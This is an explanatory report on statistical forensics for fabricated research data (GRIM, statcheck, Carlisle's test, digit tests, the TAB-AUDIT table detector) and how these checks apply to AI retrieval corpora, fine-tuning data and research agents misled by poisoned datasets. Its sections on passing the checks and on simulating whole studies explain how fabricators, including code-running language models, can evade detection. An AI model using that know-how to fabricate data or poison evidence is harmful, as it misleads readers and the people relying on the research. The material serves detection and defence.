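Suppose a paper reports that 28 people rated something in whole numbers from 1 to 7, with a mean of 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number, so the mean must be a whole number divided by 28. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32, so the nearest possible totals are 145 and 146. But 145/28 rounds to 5.18 and 146/28 to 5.21, so no set of 28 ratings has a mean that rounds to 5.19.

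The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which Nicholas Brown and James Heathers introduced in 2016, checks whether a reported mean of whole-number data is possible given the number of people. For example, 28 people can produce only 28 different means between one whole number and the next. Those means are more than 0.01 apart, so they round to 28 different two-decimal values, and the other 72 of the 100 values in that range are impossible. With N people, a random two-decimal mean fails the test with probability (100 − N)/100. When N is 100 or more, every two-decimal value is possible, so the test has no power.

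GRIM is a stronger test when applied to several means. If someone makes up five means for groups of 28 without calculating them from data, the chance of all five passing is about 0.2%. With groups of 90, the chance is 59%.

Few papers report numbers that GRIM can test. In *The GRIM Test*, Brown and Heathers (2017) looked at 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals and could test only 71. Of these, 36 had at least one inconsistent mean and 16 had several. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine datasets. All nine confirmed at least one reporting error, and three articles needed extensive corrections. In one case, however, some means that seemed impossible were possible because the scale averaged several questions.

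That mistake is easy to make. If each person's score is the average of three ratings, the group's mean must be a whole number divided by 3N, which allows three times as many means. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic reported that several means were impossible, but the original researchers replied that the scores combined two or three ratings, which made some of those means possible. The same mistake can happen with ages, because researchers may record them in fractions of a year.

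A correctly calculated mean can also fail GRIM if it was truncated instead of rounded. A trial of relaxation for cancer patients reported means of 5.67 and 5.77 for 40 people per group, and both fail. Yet 227/40 is 5.675 and 231/40 is 5.775, so dropping the third decimal would give exactly those figures. The journal later retracted the article, but after wider concerns about its data and p-values.

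### Standard deviations and possible datasets

GRIMMER, which Jordan Anaya devised in 2016, extends GRIM to standard deviations. If ten people give whole-number answers with a mean of 3.40, the answers add up to 34. Their squares must also add up to an even number, because a whole number and its square are either both odd or both even. Totals of 128 and 130 for the squares give standard deviations of 1.17 and 1.26, so a reported value of 1.20 fails. But it passes under another common formula, which divides by ten instead of nine, so an analyst has to know which formula the researchers used.

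SPRITE reconstructs datasets that could have produced the reported figures. The software starts with whole numbers that have the right mean, then keeps the mean fixed by raising one value and lowering another until the standard deviation also matches. For example, 20 people answering on a scale from 1 to 7 could have a mean of 1.30 and a standard deviation of 1.34, which both pass the earlier tests. But the only data that fit are nineteen 1s and a single 7. An analyst would want to see the raw data, though one participant's careless click could explain the 7.

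### statcheck and its accuracy

The program statcheck, by Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten, recomputes p-values from other reported statistics. For a t-test, which often compares two averages, it uses the t-value and the degrees of freedom, a number that depends on the sample size. If a paper reports a t-value of 1.96 with 30 degrees of freedom, the unrounded t-value lies between 1.955 and 1.965, so the p-value must be between .0587 and .0600. Statcheck would accept a reported p-value of .059 but flag "p < .05" as a gross inconsistency, meaning one that changes whether the result counts as significant. The flag would be wrong if the researchers had run a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction and halves the p-value here.

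Mismatches are common. In the first large survey, Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 16,695 psychology articles, and it flagged at least one p-value in 49.6% of them and a gross inconsistency in 12.9% (results reproduced in Pleunes, 2025, *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*). *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics*, by Etemady and Roettger, also found inconsistencies in 49% of the articles that used significance tests.

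Researchers disagree about how many of these flags are right. Nuijten and colleagues compared statcheck with hand-coded results in *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017). They reported a sensitivity of 85.3% to 100% and a specificity of 96.0% to 100%, depending on settings and assumptions. But these figures cover only the 685 of 1,120 results (61%) that statcheck could read, because the program needs results in the exact style of the American Psychological Association. *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (Böschen, 2024) reports that the critic Schmidt reused the study's results and put the sensitivity at 52%. Presumably Schmidt counted errors in the unread results as misses.

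High specificity also doesn't guarantee that most flags are right, because most p-values are correct and even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. On its default settings, statcheck flagged 60 results in the validation study, and 26 of those flags were wrong. Eighteen of the 26 were debatable, such as flags on "p = .000", which is impossible as an exact value but usually means a very small one. If these count as real errors, eight false alarms remain.

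In *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016), Schmidt mainly objected that statcheck can't handle p-values that researchers have properly adjusted, for example because they ran many tests. Such adjustments do cause some flags, but not most of them. When Nuijten and colleagues examined articles that mentioned such corrections, they could link only 97 of 798 inconsistencies to the corrections.

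Böschen, who develops a competing tool, ran statcheck on 187 short made-up results. It missed those with a semicolon in place of a comma and misread many unfamiliar statistics as chi-squared tests. Because the examples were made up, they don't show how often these failures occur with real papers.

In 2016, a researcher automatically posted statcheck reports on PubPeer, a website for discussing published papers. Some of the alleged errors were false positives, according to PsychOpen, a psychology publisher. The German Psychological Society objected to publishing alleged errors without first asking the papers' authors. In *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016), the researcher promised to rescan the articles with a newer version of statcheck.

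### Why a failed check usually means a mistake

Even a correct flag is weak evidence of fraud. Researchers often copy numbers by hand from statistical software into a manuscript, and they mistype digits, swap two results or forget to update a sample size after excluding a participant. If half of honest papers contain an inconsistent p-value, statcheck has a specificity of about 50% as a test for fraud. If 1% of papers were fabricated and statcheck flagged all of them, only about 2% of the flagged papers would be fabricated. Counting only gross inconsistencies would raise this to about 7%.

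Each flag has a specific reason, however, that anyone with a calculator can check. Authors can respond by explaining how they built a scale or sharing the data. Many failures that the authors can't explain are much stronger evidence of a serious problem than a single one.

The best-known case involves Brian Wansink, a food researcher at Cornell University. In late 2016 Wansink wrote a blog post praising a visiting researcher who had drawn several papers from the data of a failed study at a pizza buffet. Tim van der Zee, Anaya and Brown examined four of the papers and in January 2017 listed about 150 inconsistencies, found using only the published statistics. The number of diners differed within and between papers. Some tests had more degrees of freedom than there were people, which is impossible, and many test statistics didn't match the means and standard deviations. Critics then found more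 problems in Wansink's other work, including duplicated text. In September 2018 Cornell announced that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data.

Some of this work still reaches readers through chatbots. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked ChatGPT in October 2026 whether there was any trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It called a Wansink paper "the most directly relevant" and said it was peer-reviewed, but didn't mention that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. When asked about a protein involved in immune responses, ChatGPT recommended a paper retracted in 2024 for falsified data.

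Two questions can't show how often this happens, and McIntosh and Agrawal don't link the soy paper's retraction to an arithmetic check. But in both cases a journal had already withdrawn the paper, and the warning didn't reach the person asking. An operator could prevent some of these failures by checking a corpus against a list of retractions, which is easier than any forensic test.

### Running the checks with language models

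Language models could read results that statcheck misses. Pleunes had GPT-4o mini extract test results from 40 psychology articles, then recomputed the p-values with ordinary code. The script found 805 of 869 hand-coded results (93%), or 98% after Pleunes excluded 51 entries that should not have been in the hand-coded set. But Pleunes had left out eight articles whose results were in tables missing from the web versions, so the test was easier than the original test.

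GRIM was much harder to automate. Pleunes ran a similar script, using the larger GPT-4o, on 30 articles that Brown and Heathers had found suitable for the test. The table compares how many flags were correct.

| Check | Flags | Correct | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| statcheck, default settings | 60 | 34 | 57% |
| statcheck, debatable cases counted as errors | 60 | 52 | 87% |
| Pleunes's statcheck script, same rule | 64 | 60 | 94% |
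| Pleunes's GRIM script | 104 | 20 | 19% |

The GRIM script also found only 20 of the 61 errors that Brown and Heathers had marked. Most of the false alarms came from means of data that weren't whole numbers. Brown and Heathers's notes were incomplete, so some of the false alarms may be real errors. Newer models would probably do better, since GPT-4o dates from 2024.

Evidence on later models is limited. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models largely failed to find the contradictions that people had found in papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 found five that the human evaluator had missed, but the smaller GPT-5 Nano reported false inconsistencies in sample sizes and results. A newer program, *sciwrite-lint* (2026), uses language models to check whether percentages add up and sample sizes agree across a paper.

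Ordinary software also still has trouble reading tables. In *Extraction of tabulated statistical results with tableParser*, Böschen (2026) extends p-value checks to tables in web pages and Word files, but reports that extraction from PDFs often fails.

### Retrieved passages and training data

Arithmetic checks on an AI system's evidence pool don't need examples of fakes to learn from, so a new text generator doesn't make them obsolete. They are also cheap. Running Pleunes's statcheck script three times cost about two cents per article, or roughly $19,000 for a million articles.

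Most planted documents, like the PoisonedRAG passages, would still contain nothing for GRIM or statcheck to test. Even for a planted clinical trial, a RAG system may retrieve the passage with the means but not the one with the sample size. Pleunes had this problem with segments of 1,000 words, and retrieved passages are usually shorter. This affects statcheck less because a test result and its p-value normally appear side by side. An operator would do better to check whole documents before adding them to the corpus or training on them.

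It would make more sense for the operator to send papers with many unexplained failures to a person for review than to remove every paper with an inconsistent p-value. Removing them all would discard about half of the psychology articles that report significance tests, nearly all of them honest.

Numbers can also be consistent and still misleading. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced 256 numerical claims in papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported claims used numbers that were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A real mean attached to the wrong experiment can easily pass GRIM. Finding the error requires the experiment's files, which a planted document won't come with.

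### Passing the checks

An attacker can pass all these checks by inventing the data first. If someone types 28 whole numbers into a spreadsheet and lets software calculate the mean, standard deviation and p-value, the reported figures will be consistent. A language model that writes plausible means straight into a table may fail GRIM, but one that can run code can produce the dataset too. Even without a dataset, an attacker can avoid GRIM by reporting a trial with several hundred participants, because GRIM can't check two-decimal means in a sample that large.

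Honest authors already use the same tools to correct their papers. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* compared more than 7,000 articles from journals before and after two of them adopted the program. The decline in inconsistent p-values improves accuracy, but a fabricator can also use the free program to find and fix inconsistencies.

An attacker can evade these checks with very little effort and without weakening the apparent effect, whereas hiding selective publication does weaken it. An invented dataset may still contain patterns that real measurements rarely produce, but finding them usually requires the individual records.

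## Tests on raw data and trial baselines

Even when a fabricated study passes GRIM and statcheck, its invented records may differ from real measurements. Forensic statisticians look for such differences in the balance between a trial's groups, the first and last digits of its numbers, and the relations between rows and columns. Each test calculates a p-value under a null hypothesis, an assumption about what genuine data look like. A tiny p-value can mean that somebody invented the data or that the assumption was wrong.

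### Groups that are too alike or too different

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which treatment, so any difference between the groups before treatment is also due to chance. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and journal editor, built a test with this as its null hypothesis. It calculates a p-value for the difference between groups on each baseline variable, such as age or weight, and combines these into one p-value for the trial. Over many honest trials, the combined values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Values near one end mean the groups are too different, and values near the other end mean they are too alike.

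Suppose two groups of 50 people have mean ages of 54.1 and 54.2, with a standard deviation of 12 years. The standard error of the difference is 2.4 years, so the means would be this close by chance only about 3% of the time. That is unremarkable for one variable, but the probability of five unrelated variables all matching this closely by chance is about one in 25 million.

Honest trials can fail this test for several reasons. Baseline variables are often correlated, as weight and body mass index are. If the five variables always moved together, the true probability would still be 3%. Rounding can also make groups look more alike, since two means printed as 54 could differ by almost a year. Some researchers deliberately balance age or sex between groups, which makes the groups more alike than chance would. A mislabelled column can make groups look too different. If a table gives the standard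 error of each mean (1.7 years here) as the standard deviation, an ordinary difference of 2.4 years appears to have a probability of less than one in 100 billion.

Carlisle (2017), in *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling*, ran the test on 5,087 trials from eight medical journals. About 10% of honest trials should have a p-value within 0.05 of either end of the scale. The actual share was 15.2% among the 5,015 unretracted trials and 43% among the 72 retracted ones. At a stricter threshold of one in 10,000, the test flagged 1.6% of the unretracted trials and 11% of the retracted ones.

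The 11% isn't a reliable measure of the test's sensitivity, because journals had retracted some of the 72 trials for reasons other than fabrication, such as inadequate ethical approval. Also, seven of the eight trials that the strict threshold caught were by the Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii, whose fraud Carlisle had helped to expose with an earlier version of the same method. The 1.6% isn't an exact false positive rate either, since some unretracted trials may be fabricated.

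Even an extreme p-value can have an innocent cause. As Carlisle (2020) recounts in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* used a threshold of 0.01 to choose trials for investigation. One of them was PREDIMED, a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet, with a p-value below 10⁻²¹. The journal retracted the paper, but the cause was faulty randomisation at some sites, which had assigned whole households or clinics to the same diet instead of randomising individuals.

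### Last digits

The last digit of a precise measurement is mostly noise. If a machine counts 4,187 cells, nothing about the experiment favours the 7, so over many such counts each digit should appear about 10% of the time. People who make up numbers may favour some digits over others. For example, 100 invented counts might end like this:

| Last digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
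| Times it appears | 3 | 9 | 11 | 15 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| (Times − 10)² / 10 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The chi-squared statistic is the sum of the bottom row, 21.0. With ten possible digits, the test has nine degrees of freedom. If each digit were equally likely, a statistic at least this large would occur about 1.3% of the time.

Honest rounding can produce a much larger chi-squared statistic. If a nurse reads 100 blood pressures from a dial marked in steps of two, no reading ends in an odd digit. With 20 readings for each even digit, the statistic is 100. A narrow range also breaks the assumption that all final digits are equally common. If most temperatures on a ward lie between 36.5 and 37.0 °C, few readings will end in 1, 2, 3 or 4.

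Pitt and Hill (2013), in *Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Numerical Data*, checked whether genuine counts have evenly distributed last digits before using this to test a research specialist's notebooks. The specialist worked in a radiation-biology laboratory where staff copied cell counts by hand from a machine's display. Simulated counts had evenly distributed last digits, and 2,942 counts by nine colleagues were consistent with an even distribution (chi-squared 16.0, p = .067). The specialist's 5,155 counts deviated strongly from it (chi-squared 456).

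Pitt and Hill also devised a test for this laboratory's data. Staff counted colonies of surviving cells in sets of three dishes, and later analyses used only each set's average. Someone who wanted a certain average could write it down as one of the counts, then add and subtract similar amounts to get the other two. Pitt and Hill's model predicted that about 220 of the specialist's 1,343 sets would contain their own rounded average, but 690 did. Of the colleagues' 572 sets, the model predicted that 108 would, and 109 did.

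They concluded that the specialist's data were not genuine. They had noticed some of the patterns before testing for them, so the p-values look like stronger evidence than they are. But the specialist's colleagues used the same machine and nearly the same procedures, so it is hard to see what honest cause would affect only the specialist's numbers.

An analyst looking for data that were too regular might also have flagged the colleagues' colony counts, which served as controls. Their last digits were so evenly distributed (chi-squared 1.65) that chance would produce a more even set only about once in 250 tries.

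### Benford's law

Under Benford's law, the first digit of a number is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so 30.1% of numbers begin with 1 and 4.6% with 9. The law applies to data that span several orders of magnitude, such as the populations of towns, but most research data have a much narrower range. Nearly every adult's height in centimetres begins with 1, so a Benford test would flag almost any genuine table of adult heights.

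Lazebnik and Gorlitsky (2023), in *Can We Mathematically Spot Possible Manipulation of Results in Research Manuscripts*, adapted Benford's law to reported means, standard deviations and regression coefficients. Their test flagged 36 of 50 altered datasets and 7 of 50 unaltered ones. But the alteration was random noise, which a fraudster would have little reason to add.

They then tested 100 economics papers and reported manipulation in 3 of them at a 96% confidence level. If that level has its usual meaning, the test would flag about 4 honest papers in 100 by chance. They also flagged 12 papers at 90%, 8 at 92%, 6 at 94% and 2 at 98%, all close to what chance would produce. So these results are not evidence that any of the papers were manipulated.

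### What a spreadsheet adds

A search for copied records needs the individual data. Its null hypothesis is that each row describes a different person, so two rows should rarely agree in many columns. However, different people can easily match by chance when each column has only a few possible values. With ten yes-or-no questions and equally likely answers, 100 real patients would produce about five pairs of identical rows. Identical ages, heights, weights and blood results are much less likely to occur by chance, although honest researchers sometimes paste the same block of data twice.

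Carlisle looked for copying and other problems in 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between February 2017 and March 2020. He found false data in 67 (44%) of the 153 trials for which he had a spreadsheet and in 6 (2%) of the 373 for which he did not. False data included duplicated rows, figures copied from other papers, impossible values and wrong calculations.

The two groups were not comparable, because at first Carlisle asked for spreadsheets only when something looked suspicious. A fairer comparison is between submissions before and after early 2019, when the journal began routinely asking for spreadsheets with submissions from seven countries, including China, India and Egypt. Across all submissions, with or without a spreadsheet, the share in which he found false data rose from 4% to 29%. Fabrication itself is unlikely to have increased that much so quickly,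 so most of the rise probably came from having the spreadsheets.

Carlisle found copied segments in one published trial's spreadsheet of 536 rows and 91 columns after sorting the rows by age, height and weight. The paper had gone through five revisions before anyone at the journal asked for the data. In another trial, he noticed repeated sequences only at the fourth revision, and the authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the numbers. Summary figures occasionally reveal fabrication too. One trial without a spreadsheet reported 32 rates with an even number of patients in each, which would happen by chance about once in four billion tries.

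The 44% is one expert's judgment, not a fraud rate. Carlisle calls this reliance on one person's judgment the paper's most important problem. He labelled 40 of the 153 trials "zombie", meaning fatally flawed. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) describes these trials as containing fabricated data, but Carlisle's label covered incompetence as well as lying.

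His baseline test would have missed most of the trials with false data. At a threshold of 0.01, it flagged 12 of the 73 trials in which he found false data (16%) and 13 of the other 453 (3%). The 16% may be too high, because a low p-value was often his reason for requesting the spreadsheet.

### Researchers who fabricated on request

A common weakness of evidence from real cases is that nobody knows which unflagged datasets were fake. Hartgerink and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, avoided this by paying researchers to fabricate data and comparing it with genuine data from large multi-laboratory projects.

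In their first study, 39 psychologists invented summary figures for experiments on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. In the second, 28 researchers invented figures for each participant in a Stroop experiment, in which people name the colour a word is printed in, though the word may spell a different colour. In each study, the participants who made the three hardest fakes to detect earned a bonus. The table gives the AUROC of each test, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

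| Test | Summary figures (39 fake, 36 genuine) | Participant figures (28 fake, 21 genuine) |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsignificant results too close to no difference | 0.50–0.52 | – |
| Standard deviations too similar | 0.76–0.83 (allowing for varied conditions) | 1.00 |
| Effect too large | 0.73–0.76 | 0.98 |
| Unusual correlations | – | 0.55–0.83 |
| Last digits | – | 0.38–0.51 |
| First digits (Benford) | – | 0.02–0.55 |

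Checking last digits was useless for detecting fabrication here. Looking for nonsignificant differences that were too small, the idea behind the "too alike" half of Carlisle's test, did no better than guessing. On most measures, invented response times followed Benford's law more closely than real ones did, the opposite of what the test assumes. The fabricated data were detectable because their effects were too large and their standard deviations too similar.

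Despite its perfect score, the test of standard deviations flagged every dataset at the usual threshold of .05, including the genuine ones. It separated the fakes only when Hartgerink and colleagues compared them with genuine results from the same kind of experiment. In the first study, the best version of the test had no false alarms at a threshold of .01, but it caught only 9 of the 39 fakes.

More detailed data also doesn't fully explain the higher scores in the second study. The effect-size test uses only summary results in both studies, yet its score rose from about 0.75 to 0.98, probably because the Stroop experiment was harder to fake. Hartgerink and colleagues advise against running these tests automatically on large numbers of papers and recommend comparing suspect data with genuine data on the same topic.

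### Datasets from language models

In November 2023, a group led by the Italian ophthalmologist Giuseppe Giannaccare reported that GPT-4 could fabricate a clinical trial. According to the magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, they used the model with its data-analysis tool to invent results for two types of corneal transplant in people with keratoconus, an eye disease.

In *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?*, Wjst examined the dataset with a script he called "quick & dirty" and listed seven flaws. No values were missing, which he considered impossible in real life. Some patients' names did not match their sex, many patients were exactly 17 years old, and elective operations took place at weekends. A measure of vision had only five different values, and the second and third digits of two variables were unevenly distributed. Finding most of these flaws required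 knowledge of how hospitals work, and only the last depended on a digit test.

Wjst then joined Giannaccare's group for a follow-up, *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025), in which they had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets for fictional eye studies. They found signs of fabrication in 103 of 304 checks (34%). The checks flagged mismatched names, weekend visits and implausibly weak correlations between variables 12 times each, but repeated patterns in last digits only 7 times.

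They then gave a customised version of the model detailed instructions to avoid such flaws and generated 12 more datasets. Flags fell to 14 of 304 checks (4.6%), and four datasets passed as authentic. Both batches were fake, so the comparison doesn't give a false positive rate. Genuine datasets would also fail some checks, and it is hard to say whether the other eight would have stood out among real ones without knowing how many.

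Evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) compared model-generated readings for an electrical circuit with readings from a real experiment. Separate instruments have different errors, so measured voltages and currents never fit Ohm's law exactly. The typical mismatch was about 0.006 ohms in the real data. In data from a model-written script, it was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is no more than a computer's rounding error. The script had presumably calculated one quantity from the others. Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models can't generate valid data for truly new experiments, but one circuit is weak evidence for such a general claim.

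A better-informed user can avoid that mistake. In *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI*, Frolov and Kravchenko (2026) had ChatGPT simulate quantum devices from textbook equations, then add noise and sudden jumps like those in real measurements. ChatGPT also reproduced the noise spectrum of a common laboratory amplifier from recordings they supplied. In another demonstration, it altered a narrow strip of a real measurement so that an ordinary result resembled a major discovery. Experts who knew what to ask for ran these demonstrations, which don't show how often a fake would get past a reviewer.

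### Why simulation defeats the simple tests

The baseline and digit tests work when people type in numbers that feel random to them. A fabricator can instead simulate the whole study, including enrollment, random allocation, responses and measurement. The null hypothesis of random allocation is then true of the fake data, so Carlisle's test would flag them no more often than data from honest trials. Last digits would also look normal because they would come from simulated measurement noise.

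Relations between variables are harder to fabricate convincingly. A spreadsheet with 91 columns has 4,095 pairs of columns, and the fabricator doesn't know which pairs an examiner will check. Real records also have patterns over time and in what is missing. For example, clinics close on holidays, and patients drop out for reasons related to their illness.

These relations can't be worked out from the averages alone. Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, gave three language models summary statistics for 12 variables from hip-fracture patients and asked each for 1,000 records. The averages typically differed from their targets by only 0.03 standard deviations in one dataset and by 0.16 in another. But the prompts contained no correlations, so the models had to fill those in from general knowledge.

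Frolov and Kravchenko found that ChatGPT failed to carry earlier changes through a long series of measurements on one device. They therefore recommend that researchers share large volumes of original data, since a real experiment can leave thousands of files whose timestamps, temperatures and instrument settings must all agree. This obstacle to fabrication may not last, because an agent that generates every file from one stored simulation wouldn't need to track each change.

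An examiner also has to know which relations to expect in genuine data. Wjst, for example, did not expect a strong correlation between vision before and after the transplant, and noted that a genuine clinical dataset would have helped. A fabricator who changes only the outcome in a real dataset preserves most of the genuine relations. The best check is then to compare the data with the original, if the examiner can find it.

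### Datasets for agents and fine-tuning

These tests suit AI systems best when the systems read the raw records. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) altered existing datasets on five topics, such as hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and placed them where three AI research agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) could find them. In about 50% of 450 runs, the final report presented the false finding without a caveat. The agents flagged the manipulation in only 6% of runs.

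Gyevnár and colleagues then warned the agents about poisoning and had them audit each dataset's origins. The agents looked for papers that cited the dataset, signs that other people used it, statistical anomalies and conflicts with related datasets. With the warning and audit, no run ended with a false finding without a caveat, and the detection rate rose to 77%. Agents still used the poisoned data in 40% of runs.

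Simple anomalies, such as impossible values, and conflicts with related datasets best predicted whether an agent would rate a poisoned dataset as high-risk. A careful attacker can remove impossible values, but conflicts with genuine data are harder to remove because the attacker wants the dataset to support a different conclusion. An agent can find these conflicts only on topics where other data exist. An operator would also need to know how often the audit rejects genuine datasets, because most flags could be false alarms if poisoned datasets are rare.

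Fine-tuning data, the smaller sets of examples developers use to adjust a trained model, also come as individual records. Most are text, such as questions with sample answers, so digit tests have few numbers to check. Searches for duplicates can be run on text, but honest datasets also contain many near-copies.

In numerical data, a few planted rows are hard to detect among the genuine ones. Suppose a fabricator had the same digit habits as in the chi-squared example but contributed only 1% of the rows, and the other rows had evenly distributed digits. The dataset would need about a million rows, instead of 100, for those habits to produce the same statistic of 21. Testing each contributor's rows separately would avoid this dilution, if the developer knows who contributed which rows.

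A RAG system usually retrieves text without the raw records. At best, a passage from a trial report might include the baseline table, which is enough to run Carlisle's test but not to search for copied patients. An operator could follow *Anaesthesia* and ask for the spreadsheet of patient data before adding a trial to the corpus. But many honest researchers can't share that data, so excluding every trial without it would remove a lot of genuine evidence.

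## Detecting result tables written by language models

Most papers come without their raw data, but nearly every experimental paper has tables of results. *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) presents a detector that uses only those tables to identify papers made up by a language model. It looks for numbers that don't fit the words around them, whereas GRIM and the digit tests look for numbers that are impossible or oddly distributed. A model trained on thousands of results tables can easily imitate their headings and labels, but it has no experiment to take the numbers from.

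### Perplexity and the mismatch score

A language model processes text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicted the tokens that actually came next:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i. If the model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10, the same as if each token had been one of ten equally likely options.

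TAB-AUDIT splits each table into two strings. The text skeleton keeps the title, headings and row labels but replaces every number with a placeholder. The digit stream keeps only the numbers, split into characters so that 12.34 becomes "1 2 . 3 4". A second model, called the observer, calculates the perplexity of each string. The observer can be small and old, such as GPT-2 from 2019.

The mismatch score is the digit stream's perplexity minus the skeleton's, on a logarithmic scale. If the digits have a perplexity of 12 and the skeleton 5, the difference is 7 and the score is log(1 + 7), or about 2.1. A high score means a conventional-looking table contains unusual numbers, which Huang and colleagues expect of fabricated tables.

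The detector also uses the table's shape, such as its number of rows and columns, and simple checks on the numbers. The table below gives average scores for some of these checks.

| Check | Human tables | GPT-4o tables |
|---|---|---|
| Rows where one number is the difference between two others | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Share of numbers taken up by the most common value | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Columns that only rise or only fall | 0.19 | 0.42 |
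| How nearly sorted the columns are | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Decimal places per number | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Huang and colleagues explain the first row by noting that real tables often report gains over an earlier method, so some numbers follow from others. They attribute the next three rows to models' tendency to drift into repeated values and tidy progressions.

Some of these differences might reflect the size of the tables. A column with two different numbers always rises or falls, and a row needs at least three numbers for one to be the difference between two others. One GPT-4o table in the paper compares a baseline with a "Proposed Framework" on two measures, so it has only four numbers. If GPT-4o's tables are usually this small, the checks would make them look artificial whatever the numbers were.

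The software scores a whole paper by taking the median of each feature across the paper's tables and passing these medians to a classifier. The best version uses a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.2

Huang and colleagues collected 1,012 recent human-written preprints that report experiments in natural language processing, the study of software that handles human language. They gave GPT-4o the abstracts of related papers and had it write 976 complete papers with invented results. A separate holdout set, not used for training, has 203 human-written papers and 197 written by GPT-5.2.

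Three doctoral students in computer science found the fake tables hard to recognise. They judged 25 real tables and 25 written by GPT-4o, each shown without the rest of its paper, and their AUROC was 0.66. That figure is imprecise because there were only three judges, and it isn't directly comparable with the detector's score because the detector uses all the tables in a paper.

The next table shows the detector's results when Huang and colleagues set its threshold to flag 5% of human papers. The share of human papers it actually flagged ranged from 3.0% to 7.4%, and was 5.4% on both sets for the random forest version. The other three versions use logistic regression, which scores a paper by a weighted sum of its features.

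| Detector | GPT-4o: AUROC | GPT-4o: fakes found | GPT-5.2: AUROC | GPT-5.2: fakes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features, random forest | 0.987 | 93.3% | 0.883 | 21.8% |
| All features, logistic regression | 0.986 | 85.6% | 0.825 | 6.1% |
| Perplexity only, GPT-2 as observer | 0.884 | 37.4% | 0.855 | 17.3% |
| Perplexity only, Llama as observer | 0.866 | 24.6% | 0.881 | 9.6% |

The best detector found 93.3% of the fabricated papers written by the language model used to make its training examples, but only 21.8% of those written by a newer model. Researchers call this change of model between training and testing "generator shift". If 1% of papers were fabricated, the shift would cut the positive predictive value, the share of flagged papers that are actually fabricated, from about 15% to 4%.

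AUROC fell much less, from 0.987 to 0.883, because it compares every fake with every human paper, including the many human papers with low scores. Suppose every fake outscored 94% of human papers but none outscored the top 6%. The AUROC would be 0.94, yet a threshold that flags 5% of human papers would find no fakes. Similarly, the published figures imply that the GPT-5.2 fakes the random forest missed still outscored about 86% of human papers on average. In the table's last row, AUROC rose slightly while the share of fakes found fell by more than half.

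Detectors for ordinary prose have the same problem. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on one collection of texts and tested it on another. In one such test, the detector had an AUROC of 0.920 but found only 4.2% of the machine-written texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

GPT-5.2's tables may be harder to detect because they are more elaborate. One example compares four systems in four settings and gives a correct average for each system. The detector scored the paper containing it 0.75, compared with 0.9992 for the paper with the four-number table.

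Retraining on the newer generator's fakes would probably help, but a defender has to know which generator an attacker uses. Huang and colleagues also varied the training generator and the observer, using only the perplexity features, and no combination was best on every test set. A detector trained on GPT-4o's fakes with Llama as observer found 89.8% of the GPT-5.2 papers but also flagged 14.9% of human papers. With GPT-2 as observer, it found 45.2% of the GPT-5.2 papers and flagged 6.4% of human papers. The main test of the same features and observer had found only 17.3% of the GPT-5.2 papers, so the result also depends heavily on which papers are in the training set.

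Across that experiment, a threshold meant to flag 5% of human papers flagged between 4.3% and 17%. Small samples probably explain some of this. In the main benchmark, Huang and colleagues set the threshold using 51 human papers, so the two or three highest-scoring papers determined its value.

The detector flagged fewer published papers than expected. Huang and colleagues ran it on 1,469 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and it flagged 17, or 1.2%. Nobody knows whether any of the 17 are fabricated, but false positives make up at most 1.2% of the papers tested.

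### Fabrication or machine authorship

In the benchmark, people wrote up all the real results and models wrote up all the invented ones. A detector could therefore separate the two groups just by recognising how GPT-4o lays out a table.

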